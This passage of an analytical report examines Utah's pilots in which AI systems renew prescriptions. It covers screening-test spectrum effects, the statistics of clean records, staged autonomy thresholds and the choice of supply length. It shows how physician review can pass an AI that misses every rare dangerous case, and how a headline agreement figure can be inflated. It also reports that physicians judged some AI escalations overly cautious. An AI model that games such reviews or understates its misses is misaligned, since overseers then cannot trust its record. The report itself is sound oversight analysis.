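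PERC has an explicit risk limit, which the reported terms of Legion's rule lack. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, the protocol of the randomised trial PROPER, gives this limit as a 1.8 percent chance of an embolism, below which further testing is likely to do more harm than good. In the study that introduced PERC, 1.4 percent of the low-risk patients who met all the criteria had an embolism.

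Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, pooled individual records from 23 studies and more than 35,000 patients with a suspected embolism. They compared PERC in people who had come to an emergency department on their own with PERC in people whom another doctor had referred. In both groups, they combined it with a points score that had to show a fairly low risk:

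| | Came on their own | Referred by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Average prevalence of embolism | 7 percent | 20 percent |
| Sensitivity | 95.7 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Specificity | 22 percent | 12 percent |
| Embolism among patients whom PERC cleared | 1.1 percent | 6.0 percent |

Sensitivity was lower in the lower-risk group, as the theory predicts, but only by two percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in prevalence mattered far more. Among referred patients, 6.0 percent of those the rule cleared had an embolism, compared with 1.1 percent in the lower-risk group. The rule therefore meets the 1.8 percent limit only in the lower-risk group.

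Other figures for PERC show the opposite pattern. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism* gives a sensitivity of 96 percent in low-risk patients, 8 percent of whom had an embolism, and 100 percent in very-low-risk patients, 2 percent of whom had one. When embolisms are that rare, a sensitivity of 100 percent is usually based on only a few cases, so these figures are weak evidence against a spectrum effect. They do suggest that any effect on PERC is small.

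One likely reason is that PERC sends about four in five patients without an embolism for further tests, so it has few chances to miss someone who has one. A check with a specificity of 95 percent clears far more people, so subtle cases can more easily be among them. A company could protect its check against a spectrum effect by making it escalate more readily, but at PERC's specificity of 22 percent, the AI in the worked example would send more than 7,700 of 9,900 safe patients to a clinician.

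Differences between tests also matter less when prevalence is low. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) uses published sensitivities of 81 and 88 percent for two tests for latent tuberculosis. If 30 percent of 10,000 people are infected, choosing the better test avoids 210 missed cases, but if 1 percent are infected, it avoids only seven. A regulator might reasonably accept a mediocre check for patients who rarely get worse, provided that their risk really is low and the consequences of a miss are not extreme.

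### Predicting danger after a faint

The San Francisco Syncope Rule, from 2004, has held up less well. Syncope is a brief loss of consciousness with full recovery. Most causes are harmless, but a few, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, can kill within days. The rule classifies patients as at risk if they have a history of heart failure, an abnormal heart tracing, shortness of breath, a low red blood cell count, or a systolic blood pressure below 90 on arrival. Everyone else is classified as low-risk.

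The rule's developers reported a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 56 percent for serious events within seven days. Sensitivity has been much less consistent in later reports, and *Updated Geriatric Cardiology Guidelines of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* (2019) gives a range of 74 to 98 percent. At the bottom of that range, the rule would miss about one in four patients who go on to have a serious event, instead of one in 50.

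Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Stiell and colleagues (2014), in *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients*, offer an explanation that fits the spectrum effect. They distinguish problems already present in the emergency department, such as a heart attack or heavy bleeding, which doctors need to detect, from later arrhythmias and deaths, which doctors need to predict. All nine earlier studies that produced syncope rules had included patients whose serious problem emerged during the emergency visit. Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues say this biased the rules towards obvious cases and led to poor results on new patients. Doctors need a rule mainly for patients who seem well enough to go home, because they would already keep someone who is having a heart attack in hospital.

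This probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose half of the serious outcomes were obvious at once and the rule caught them all. An overall sensitivity of 98 percent would then mean 96 percent for the later outcomes. For that figure to fall to 74 percent, about 92 percent of all outcomes would have to be obvious at once, but Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues estimate that roughly half occur after the emergency visit. Some of the drop may have occurred because developers often fit a rule too closely to their first set of patients. Doctors may also have applied the rule differently, since it counts as abnormal any heart rhythm other than the normal one and any new change on the tracing.

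Syncope rules also share a weakness with look-back windows. *A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* points out that they record whether heart disease is present, but not whether it is getting better or worse. They also depend heavily on patients' accounts of their history, which may be wrong or incomplete.

### How regular is the pattern?

Dipsticks and smear tests may be unusually bad cases, since researchers have less reason to write about a test that performs equally well everywhere. Large surveys give a better idea of what is typical. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and accuracy. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

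A larger 2023 survey did find that sensitivity tended to rise and specificity tended to fall as prevalence increased. It covered 6,909 accuracy studies and ranked studies of the same test by prevalence. The odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter of studies as in the bottom quarter, while the odds that it would correctly clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

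These ratios imply that a typical test changes only modestly in a low-risk group, and partly for the better. If sensitivity is 90 percent where the disease is most common, it would be about 86 percent where the disease is rarest. In the worked example, the number of missed patients would then rise from 10 to 14, not to 40. Specificity would rise from 95 to nearly 98 percent, which would halve the number of safe patients the AI escalates.

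Still, an average over thousands of tests may not hold for any one of them. Prevalence can differ between studies because of geography or how a clinic recruits patients. A stability rule lowers prevalence by removing people who show signs of illness, and the check may rely on the same signs. That is more like the dipstick study than like an average difference between hospitals, so an effect larger than four percentage points would not be surprising.

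Sensitivity can also fall when prevalence rises. Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, built a model to identify chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women from nine facts, such as smoking, self-rated health and arthritis. It flags anyone whose predicted chance of having the disease is at least 9.81 percent. They developed it on a survey of American women and then tried it, unchanged, on an English survey and on patients at a Chinese hospital:

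| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, development group | 9.8 percent | 68 percent | 72 percent |
| England | 6.8 percent | 65 percent | 73 percent |
| China, hospital | 17.1 percent | 37 percent | 88 percent |

The model was by far the least sensitive in the Chinese hospital, although under the usual pattern it would have been the most sensitive there. The hospital had 2.76 times as many cases as the model predicted. Smoking was the strongest predictor, but 85 percent of the Chinese women had never smoked, compared with 52 percent of the American group used to develop the model. Many of the women with lung disease had therefore probably never smoked, so the model gave them low scores.

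Du and colleagues call this spectrum bias, although some of it could reflect differences between countries in how people get lung disease or how doctors diagnose it. The result still fits the idea that a test misses cases without the signs it looks for. The disease was more common in the Chinese hospital, but cases there were harder for this model to recognise. An AI's check could have trouble recognising cases among patients admitted by a stability rule for a similar reason. Prevalence alone can't show whether it does, so someone has to measure how well the check works on those patients.

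### Testing the check on admitted patients

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on the population doctors will use it on. For an AI that renews prescriptions, that means patients who have already passed the stability rule. A clinician who hasn't seen the AI's decision would need to interview these patients soon after the request, including those the AI cleared. If clinicians looked only at the escalated cases, they would never find the ones the AI missed.

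Measuring sensitivity in a low-risk group takes many patients. For their own syncope study, Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues expected to need 5,000 patients to observe 125 cases of their planned main outcome, a serious event after the patient had left the emergency department. If 1 percent of admitted refill requests come from deteriorating patients, finding 100 such patients would take about 10,000 interviews. An observed sensitivity of 60 percent would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, narrow enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 90 percent. An ordinary audit of a small sample would contain far fewer deteriorating patients.

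A cheaper first step would be to run the AI's check on everyone at a mixed clinic and report its sensitivity separately for patients who would have passed the stability rule. Splitting the results by how long each patient had been unwell would help too. If the check found 95 percent of manic episodes after a month but 40 percent in the first week, a single overall sensitivity would not be useful to Legion. With both figures and data on how recently its own patients' episodes had begun, the company could estimate how the check would perform on them.

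## The AI's own clean record as grounds for autonomy

In Utah's refill pilots, each AI starts under full human review, and the company can reduce that review after a run of decisions that doctors endorse. The state does not require a study with thousands of interviews before it lets an AI renew prescriptions alone. It applies the logic of a stability rule to the AI itself, treating a clean recent record as a reason for less supervision. This approach can have the same weakness, because a record of mostly easy cases may provide little evidence of how the AI handles a patient who has just become ill.

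### How an AI earns autonomy in Utah

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a licensed physician must review Legion's first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. Legion advances only if the physician agrees with more than 98 percent of the AI's decisions. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, and the agreement rate must be above 99 percent. After that, they check only a random sample each month.

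The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic uses the same blocks of 250 and 1,000, but counts patients instead of requests. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI, separately for approvals and refusals, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. After the first 1,250 patients, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the middle phase as a 10 percent sample, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase.

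Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs then on its list. The state has since tightened this requirement. Under revised terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

A group can still contain very different drugs. Doctronic's agreement lists aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and melatonin in the same class as sertraline. If the state uses those classes as its groups, 250 good decisions, mostly about aspirin, could end advance review for apixaban.

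### What 250 clean decisions can show

If an AI's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 1.2 percent after 250 decisions without an error, and 0.3 percent after 1,000.

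Utah doesn't require a perfect run from Legion, though. An agreement rate above 98 percent allows up to four disagreements in 250, and one above 99 percent allows up to nine in 1,000. If every disagreement is an AI error, the bounds for an AI that only just passes are much higher:

| Decisions reviewed | Errors found | Upper 95 percent bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 1.2 percent |
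| 250 | 4 | 3.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3 percent |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.6 percent |

Even the best of these bounds is an average over all requests, most of which are easy. Suppose that 1 percent of requests come from patients in a sudden transition, so that the first 250 contain about 2.5 of them on average. An AI that handles every ordinary request correctly but misses every transition will pass the first 250 if they contain no more than four transitions, which happens 89 percent of the time.

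The next 1,000 requests are a harder test, because they will contain about ten transitions and the AI can afford only nine disagreements. This AI would still pass 46 percent of the time, and its chance of getting through both reviews is 41 percent. All of this assumes that the reviewing physician recognises every miss. If physicians recognise fewer, the reviews protect much less:

| Missed transitions that physicians recognise | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
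|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89 percent | 46 percent | 41 percent |
| Half | 99 percent | 97 percent | 96 percent |
| One in five | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

The lower rows are probably closer to reality, because the physician reads only the answers that the AI saw.

An AI can therefore meet a 99 percent pass mark while failing every case of a kind that makes up less than 1 percent of requests. Reviewing more requests wouldn't fix this. If transitions made up 0.5 percent of requests, an AI that missed every transition would still almost always pass a review of 100,000 requests. The state would need a separate pass mark for dangerous cases, and enough of those cases to apply it to.

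### Planted cases and later samples

A company could test the AI on simulated dangerous cases. If it ran 300 simulated patients in early mania through the AI, and the AI escalated them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for such patients would be 1 percent. Waiting for 300 real transitions would take about 30,000 requests. But whoever writes the simulated patients has to decide how mania looks in a chat, and may make it more obvious than it is. The spectrum effect could then make the AI look better than it would be with real patients.

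Planted cases can also test the reviewers. If a company slipped 50 wrong renewals into the physicians' queue and they objected to only 20, the result would show that physicians might miss more errors than they catch, even if they usually agree with the AI. This test would only cover errors visible in the file. To find the others, the company would have to contact patients again or obtain their records from elsewhere.

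After the first 1,250 requests, physicians review so few cases that even a new and serious flaw could take months to show up. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from an American consumer advocacy group, warns that human review in staged pilots like these becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose a service makes 1,000 renewals a month, physicians check 5 percent of them, and a flaw makes 1 percent of renewals harmful. The monthly sample of 50 has only a 39 percent chance of including at least one of the ten harmful renewals. After three months the chance rises to 78 percent, but by then the service has made 30 harmful renewals. A single bad case in a sample also looks like bad luck, so the company might need to see several before it suspected a pattern.

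### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 Utah released results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. Physicians considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. Overall, they therefore agreed with about 85 percent of the AI's decisions.

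Doctronic has publicly reported 97 percent agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, that figure counts renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate on the information the AI had gathered. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. Out of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician accepted 91, the second accepted another six, and neither accepted the remaining three.

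Only the first physician's disagreements with the AI went to a second physician, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Some of the increase may be justified, since physicians disagree with one another and some first reviewers may have been too demanding. But suppose 100 renewals are unsafe and each physician independently recognises 60 percent of unsafe renewals. The first physician objects to 60. The second supports 36 of those objections and overrules 24, and nobody rechecks the 40 that the first let through. The rule behind the 97 percent figure would count the other 64 unsafe renewals as agreement. Sending a random sample of accepted renewals to the second physician as well would make the figure much fairer.

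The first physicians' requests also matter, because a physician who wants a laboratory result before renewing a drug has noticed that the AI's information may be incomplete, which is the kind of problem a reviewer can seldom detect. The second physician then judged the renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the headline figure does not reflect that concern. The second physician may have been right that the result was unnecessary, but nobody can tell without the result.

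The choice between 91 and 97 percent could decide whether an AI gains autonomy. Utah set a threshold of 98 percent for Legion, which neither figure would meet. Some newer pilots have a threshold of 95 percent, which only the higher figure would meet. Doctronic's agreement has no threshold, so the state can approve its next phase with either figure.

The company's own physicians did the reviewing. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office has since begun an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians.

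### The figures to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September, and KUER published it on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI.

Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26 percent, far below the 72 percent in the May results. Escalation can't explain the gap if the AI still recommended renewal at the earlier rate, since 72 percent of 2,317 would be about 1,670. Most likely, the two figures have different denominators. Some people who start a request give up, fail the identity check or ask for a drug that isn't on the list, and the 72 percent may cover only requests that reached a recommendation. The AI may also have become more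 cautious, or physicians may have completed many of the requests themselves.

The 13 flagged renewals are roughly consistent with the 97 percent agreement that Doctronic reports. If physicians reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, they flagged about 2.2 percent, and at least one physician accepted each of the others. If they reviewed only about 430, they flagged 3 percent, which would match the company's figure. Doctronic's claim of 97 percent agreement and its critics' claim of 13 safety concerns can therefore both be true. At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 2.2 percent would mean 2,200 renewals that two reviewing physicians rejected.

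The company also reports no adverse events. Even if reporting was perfect, fewer than 600 renewals without an adverse event leave an upper bound on the adverse event rate of at least 0.5 percent, or one in 200. For much of this period, a physician also had to approve each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Any harmful renewal the physician stopped could not cause an adverse event, so the clean record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians, and can't show what would have happened without the physicians.

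Doctronic had completed fewer than 600 renewals by September, so no more than two groups of medicines can have reached the 250 renewals set in the revised terms.

### What failure-free operation can prove

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to automate refills. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability at City University in London, published *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how anyone could know a program was reliable enough to use when its failure might kill many people. The hardest case was software that flies an airliner, where the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no test could last long enough to show that the software met the target.

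Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rough rule that if we know almost nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. The gamma-Poisson model used earlier for patients gives this result, and a simple version applies to separate decisions. If every error rate p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, the average of (1 − p)^n over these rates is 1/(n + 1), so after n clean decisions, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

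For an AI that made no errors in Legion's first 1,250 requests, this gives:

| Further decisions | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 1,250 | 50 percent |
| 5,000 | 20 percent |
| 10,000 | 11 percent |
| 100,000 | 1 percent |

Most refill errors are not catastrophic, so a refill service doesn't need the reliability of flight software. If Utah were willing to accept one harmful renewal in 10,000, about 30,000 decisions without harm would show with 95 percent confidence that the service met that limit. A large service could make that many decisions within months. But someone would have to find out whether each one was harmful, and an agreement rate doesn't measure harm.

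Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as good engineering practice or mathematical models of a system's parts, could make up for short tests. They concluded that combining the evidence would help, but not enough to reach the aircraft target. For a more modest target, other evidence can make a large difference, but it is hard to avoid giving it too much weight.

### Starting from a cautious belief

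The assumption that all error rates are equally likely is arbitrary, and a different starting belief can give a very different answer. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues addressed this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Their work led to conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend and the calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

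Suppose an assessor would tolerate an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Before seeing any decisions, they have confidence θ that the AI's rate is 1 in 10,000 or less, and no view on how the remaining belief, 1 − θ, is distributed. In the least favourable case, the AI's rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just above 1 in 1,000. An AI just over the limit can produce a long clean run by luck, whereas a much worse one would soon make an error.

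After n clean decisions, the assessor's confidence that the rate is tolerable is then at least θg/(θg + (1 − θ)b). Here g is 0.9999^n, the chance that the better AI would have a clean run, and b is 0.999^n, the chance that the worse one would. The results for three starting beliefs are:

| Clean decisions | Starting confidence 10 percent | Starting confidence 50 percent | Starting confidence 90 percent |
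|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 percent | 56 percent | 92 percent |
| 1,250 | 26 percent | 76 percent | 97 percent |
| 3,300 | 68 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |

A perfect run over the first 250 decisions adds little confidence. An assessor who began at 50 percent would rise only to 56 percent, so a decision to drop advance review at that point would depend mostly on what they believed before the pilot began.

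There was little evidence for that belief in Doctronic's case. Its proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The study found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical content), but by the 3/n rule, finding none in 500 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 percent. More importantly, diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from judging whether a drug that someone has taken for three years still suits them. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also describes the pre-launch evidence as limited.

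### Updates

All these calculations assume that the AI stays the same, but software companies rarely stop updating their products. Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety parameters, and describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. After physicians judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

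That may be a sensible change, since needless escalations waste patients' time and may leave them without their tablets. But an AI that escalates less readily is likely to miss more dangerous cases, and its old agreement rate was measured on a more cautious version. Utah's AI office seems aware of the risk. According to TechTarget, it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

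A small chance of a bad update can outweigh a long clean record. Suppose an AI has made 10,000 decisions without an error, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 0.03 percent. The company then installs an update with a 5 percent chance of introducing a flaw that would make 1 percent of decisions wrong. On average, the update adds 0.05 percentage points to the error rate, which is more than the old upper bound.

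Checking for a flaw that large takes far fewer than 10,000 new decisions. A version that gets 1 percent of its decisions wrong has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without an error. If the updated AI completes 300 without an error, and reviewers would have noticed any, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Reviewing a few hundred decisions after each major update is therefore a reasonable requirement for continuing to give the old record some weight. A subtler flaw, or one that affects only patients in transition, would take many more decisions to detect.

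Doctronic's agreement does not require its review phases to restart after an update, although the state may add safeguards at any time. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns about scope creep, including that a vendor may be able to make significant changes to an AI system already in use without the scrutiny that the original version received.

### New settings

An AI can also face new conditions without any change to its software. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and that it has talked to regulators in Arizona. A good record with blood pressure tablets in Utah is some evidence that the AI can interview patients and read a fill history, but little evidence that it can handle insulin, where a wrong dose can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar within hours.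 Utah recognises this problem by requiring the AI to build a separate record for each group of medicines.

Patients' behavior can change as well. Pavelle described repeat use of the service as "off the charts". By a fifth request, a patient knows which answers lead straight to a renewal and which lead to a wait for a doctor. Most will still answer honestly, but some could give false answers to avoid the wait. The AI's record with first-time users may therefore overstate how well it detects problems in repeat users.

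Promoting the AI changes the conditions that produced its clean record. During advance review, a physician checks its renewals before they reach the pharmacy. The record from that period therefore can't include mistakes that only matter once nobody is there to stop them, such as a fault that sends the same wrong renewal to hundreds of patients overnight.

The setting can also include other AI agents. Doctronic's proposal describes a "multi-agent AI system", along with a language model that reviews every patient interaction. If a company adds or replaces an agent in such a system, the remaining agents may behave differently even if nobody has changed them. For example, if an interviewing agent began to write shorter summaries, an agent that decides on the renewal would have less information. The relevant record is therefore the one for the whole system in its current form.

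### Promotion by track record

Giving an AI autonomy in stages resembles medical training, in which young doctors work under supervision and gradually make more decisions alone. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for licensing AI in a similar way, with common standards for when a system is ready to practise.

Comparing the AI to a new doctor is useful, but it makes the AI's record seem like stronger evidence than it is. A hospital that trusts a new doctor after a few years of good work is also relying on what it knows about thousands of earlier doctors with the same training. In conservative Bayesian inference, this means it starts with high confidence. A new AI has few predecessors whose later performance anyone has measured. And if an AI has a blind spot for early mania, it will miss it in everyone's patients, not just one doctor's.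 However, an AI can take a test with thousands of planted cases in a day and repeat it after every update, which no doctor could do.

Utah has a stricter version of staged promotion for pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats patients. Nolla Health's AI, for example, may treat mild acne with creams and gels. In the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. A company can apply to move to weekly review after the fact only if physicians agree with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to block or escalate the request. Later, physicians audit at least 10 percent of cases each month, along with every reported adverse event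 or clinical disagreement.

Counting missed hard stops separately is better than using a single agreement rate, because thousands of easy cases can't hide a dangerous miss. But the strength of the evidence still depends on the number of hard stops. If 5 percent of 300 patients had one, the AI faced only 15. An AI that misses one in ten hard stops would have a 21 percent chance of missing none of the 15. Even with no misses, the upper 95 percent bound on the AI's miss rate would be 18 percent. The state could ask for a minimum number of hard stops instead of a minimum number of cases, and use planted ones if too few occur naturally.

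An AI could also have a perfect record on every listed hard stop and still overlook a patient whose condition doesn't match any item on the list.

Promotion in these pilots is reversible. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach to the state within 24 hours, and the AI then returns to full physician review. Promotion therefore needs less evidence, because the state can correct a mistaken promotion before it affects as many people. This safeguard works only if someone connects the event to the AI's decision, which is much easier for a severe reaction to an acne cream than for a relapse five weeks after a routine refill.

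The state's evidence for the scheme is thin so far. The office's FAQ gives no results from an AI that has gone through all the stages, and no reason why the mark is 95 percent for these pilots when Legion's is 98. The office says that pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that an AI that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. It also plans to have outside auditors examine decision logs and stress-test the AI's safeguards. To find out whether promotion works, those auditors would need to follow patients after the AI's decisions and compare outcomes before and after each reduction in review. A rise in harm after promotion would show that the earlier record had been misleading, though if the harm is rare, detecting a rise might take tens of thousands of patients.

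## Limiting harm when the rule fails

Some sudden transitions will get past both the stability rule and the check, however carefully a state promotes an AI, and the harm they do will depend on what happens next. Canadian cardiologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They can estimate how much danger a driver would create for other people if the driver's heart failed, even though they can't predict when that will happen.

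### A formula for drivers with heart disease

The Canadian Cardiovascular Society's *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003) relies on a risk-of-harm formula with four terms:

RH = TD × V × SCI × Ac

RH is the risk that a driver will kill or injure someone else in the coming year. TD is the share of time the driver spends at the wheel, and V allows for the type of vehicle. SCI is the yearly chance of sudden cardiac incapacitation, such as a collapse from a dangerous heart rhythm. Ac is the chance that a collapse at the wheel kills or injures another person. An annex to the British Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Driven to despair* gives the society's values, from which the taxi driver's maximum SCI follows:

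| | Heavy truck | Taxi | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the wheel (TD) | 25 percent | 25 percent | 4 percent |
| Vehicle (V) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Chance that a collapse injures others (Ac) | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Highest acceptable SCI | 1 percent | 3.6 percent | 22 percent |

Ac is the same for everyone, based on the finding that fewer than 2 percent of reported collapses and sudden deaths among Canadian drivers injured or killed someone else. V is lower for cars than for commercial vehicles because commercial drivers are involved in about 2 percent of Canada's road accidents but 7.2 percent of the fatal ones. Dividing 2 by 7.2 gives the value for cars, 0.28.

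Each column of the table gives an RH at the limit of 1 in 20,000. Canada had no official limit, so the society derived one from the risk of drivers its guidelines already allowed on the road. A heavy truck driver could return to work three months after a heart attack if he passed an exercise test and had no disqualifying heart rhythm. He still had about a 1 percent chance of sudden incapacitation in the next year, which gives an RH of 1 in 20,000 for a truck.

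The Canadian Cardiovascular Society kept this limit in its 2023 guideline but admitted that it is arbitrary. It believes nobody else has put a number on the risk society will tolerate from drivers with medical conditions, although the European epilepsy group did so in 2005. It also acknowledges that no randomised trial has tested whether restricting these patients' driving helps.

The formula limits harm without requiring anyone to foresee a collapse. In 2003 the society thought it neither reasonable nor practical to bar everyone at risk of an acute coronary event from driving, because such people are common and nobody can predict when the event will happen. But the society could still bar people at moderate risk from driving heavy trucks.

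### A formula for refills

A collapse at the wheel does its damage within seconds, whereas a patient who relapses may get worse for weeks before anyone notices. A formula for refills therefore needs a term for time:

H = λ × D × h

H is the expected yearly harm per patient, λ is the yearly rate of sudden transitions, D is the average detection delay in days, and h is the harm from each day of delay.

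The chance that the check misses a patient in transition, m, affects D. Suppose that only the check can detect the transition, and that each supply lasts L days. On average a transition begins halfway through a supply, so the first check comes L/2 days later. If the check misses, the patient gets another one L days after that. The average number of misses before the check succeeds is m/(1 − m), so D = L × (1/2 + m/(1 − m)). For the supply lengths that Doctronic offers, this gives:

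| Chance of a miss at each request | 30-day supply | 60-day supply | 90-day supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18 days | 37 days | 55 days |
| 40 percent | 35 days | 70 days | 105 days |
| 70 percent | 85 days | 170 days | 255 days |

A mediocre check every 30 days can therefore find a problem sooner than an excellent one every 90 days. A company that cut its miss rate from 40 to 10 percent but also moved its patients from 30-day to 90-day supplies would increase its average delay in finding a problem.

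A regulator could use this formula much as the Canadians use theirs, by setting a limit for H and allowing one term to be higher if another is lower. If 30-day supplies are acceptable for patients who have 0.2 transitions a year, then 90-day supplies carry the same expected harm for patients who have about 0.07, provided the other terms are equal. Patients with a long stable history could then get longer supplies, and a drug that does more damage when things go wrong would need shorter ones.

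The comparison with driving is imperfect because the Canadian limit protects other road users, who never agreed to the risk. The harm from a bad renewal falls mostly on the patient, who may reasonably accept some extra risk for a quick refill. But patients can only make that choice if they know how long a problem might go unnoticed, and neither the companies nor the state appears to have published an estimate.

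Treating every day of delay as equally harmful is also a simplification. It may be roughly right for a depression that lasts for months. But a patient on apixaban with a bleeding ulcer could die within a day or two, so cutting the average delay from 105 days to 35 would do almost nothing to help them. For such drugs, the main options are to make the event less likely or keep the drug off the AI's list.

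### Thirty days or ninety

Suppose an AI renews drugs for 10,000 patients, who together have about 2,000 sudden transitions a year. The check misses 40 percent of patients in transition at each request and needlessly escalates 5 percent of safe requests. These figures are invented.

| Per year | 30-day supplies | 90-day supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Refill requests | 121,700 | 40,600 |
| Safe requests escalated | 5,900 | 1,900 |
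| Average detection delay | 35 days | 105 days |
| Total time in undetected transitions | 70,000 days | 210,000 days |

The shorter supply prevents 140,000 days of undetected illness and requires about 81,000 more requests. An AI handles most of those at little cost to the company. The 4,000 extra escalations would take clinicians about 670 hours at ten minutes each, roughly a third of one full-time clinician's year.

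Shorter supplies would also burden patients. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic, so a patient would pay about $49 a year for each drug instead of $16. The patient would also go to the pharmacy 12 times a year instead of four, and each renewal is another chance to run out of tablets. If 2 percent of renewals led to a gap in treatment, the shorter supply would cause about 1,600 more gaps a year.

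The benefit depends heavily on why the check misses people. The table assumes that a patient missed in March is no more likely than anyone else to be missed in April, but someone who hides suicidal thoughts once will probably hide them again. At the opposite extreme, 40 percent of patients in transition would always give reassuring answers, and the check would catch everyone else at the first opportunity. The shorter supply would then save 30 days for each of 1,200 patients, or 36,000 days, about a quarter of the original benefit for nearly the same cost. The check would miss the other 800 whatever the supply length.

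A company could also dispense 90 days of tablets and have the AI send its questions every 30 days. This would avoid the extra pharmacy trips and most of the gaps. But fewer patients would answer, because their tablets would no longer depend on it, and those getting ill might be the first to stop answering. A suicidal patient would also have more tablets at home than with a shorter supply.

### Utah's proposals for higher-risk drugs

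The last pages of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memorandum propose specific safeguards for drugs that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Removal from the list, along with similar heart rhythm drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Screening questions before every refill; a first supply of 30 days; a physician visit around day 90, then a review twice a year; current laboratory results before release |
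| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | No AI renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |

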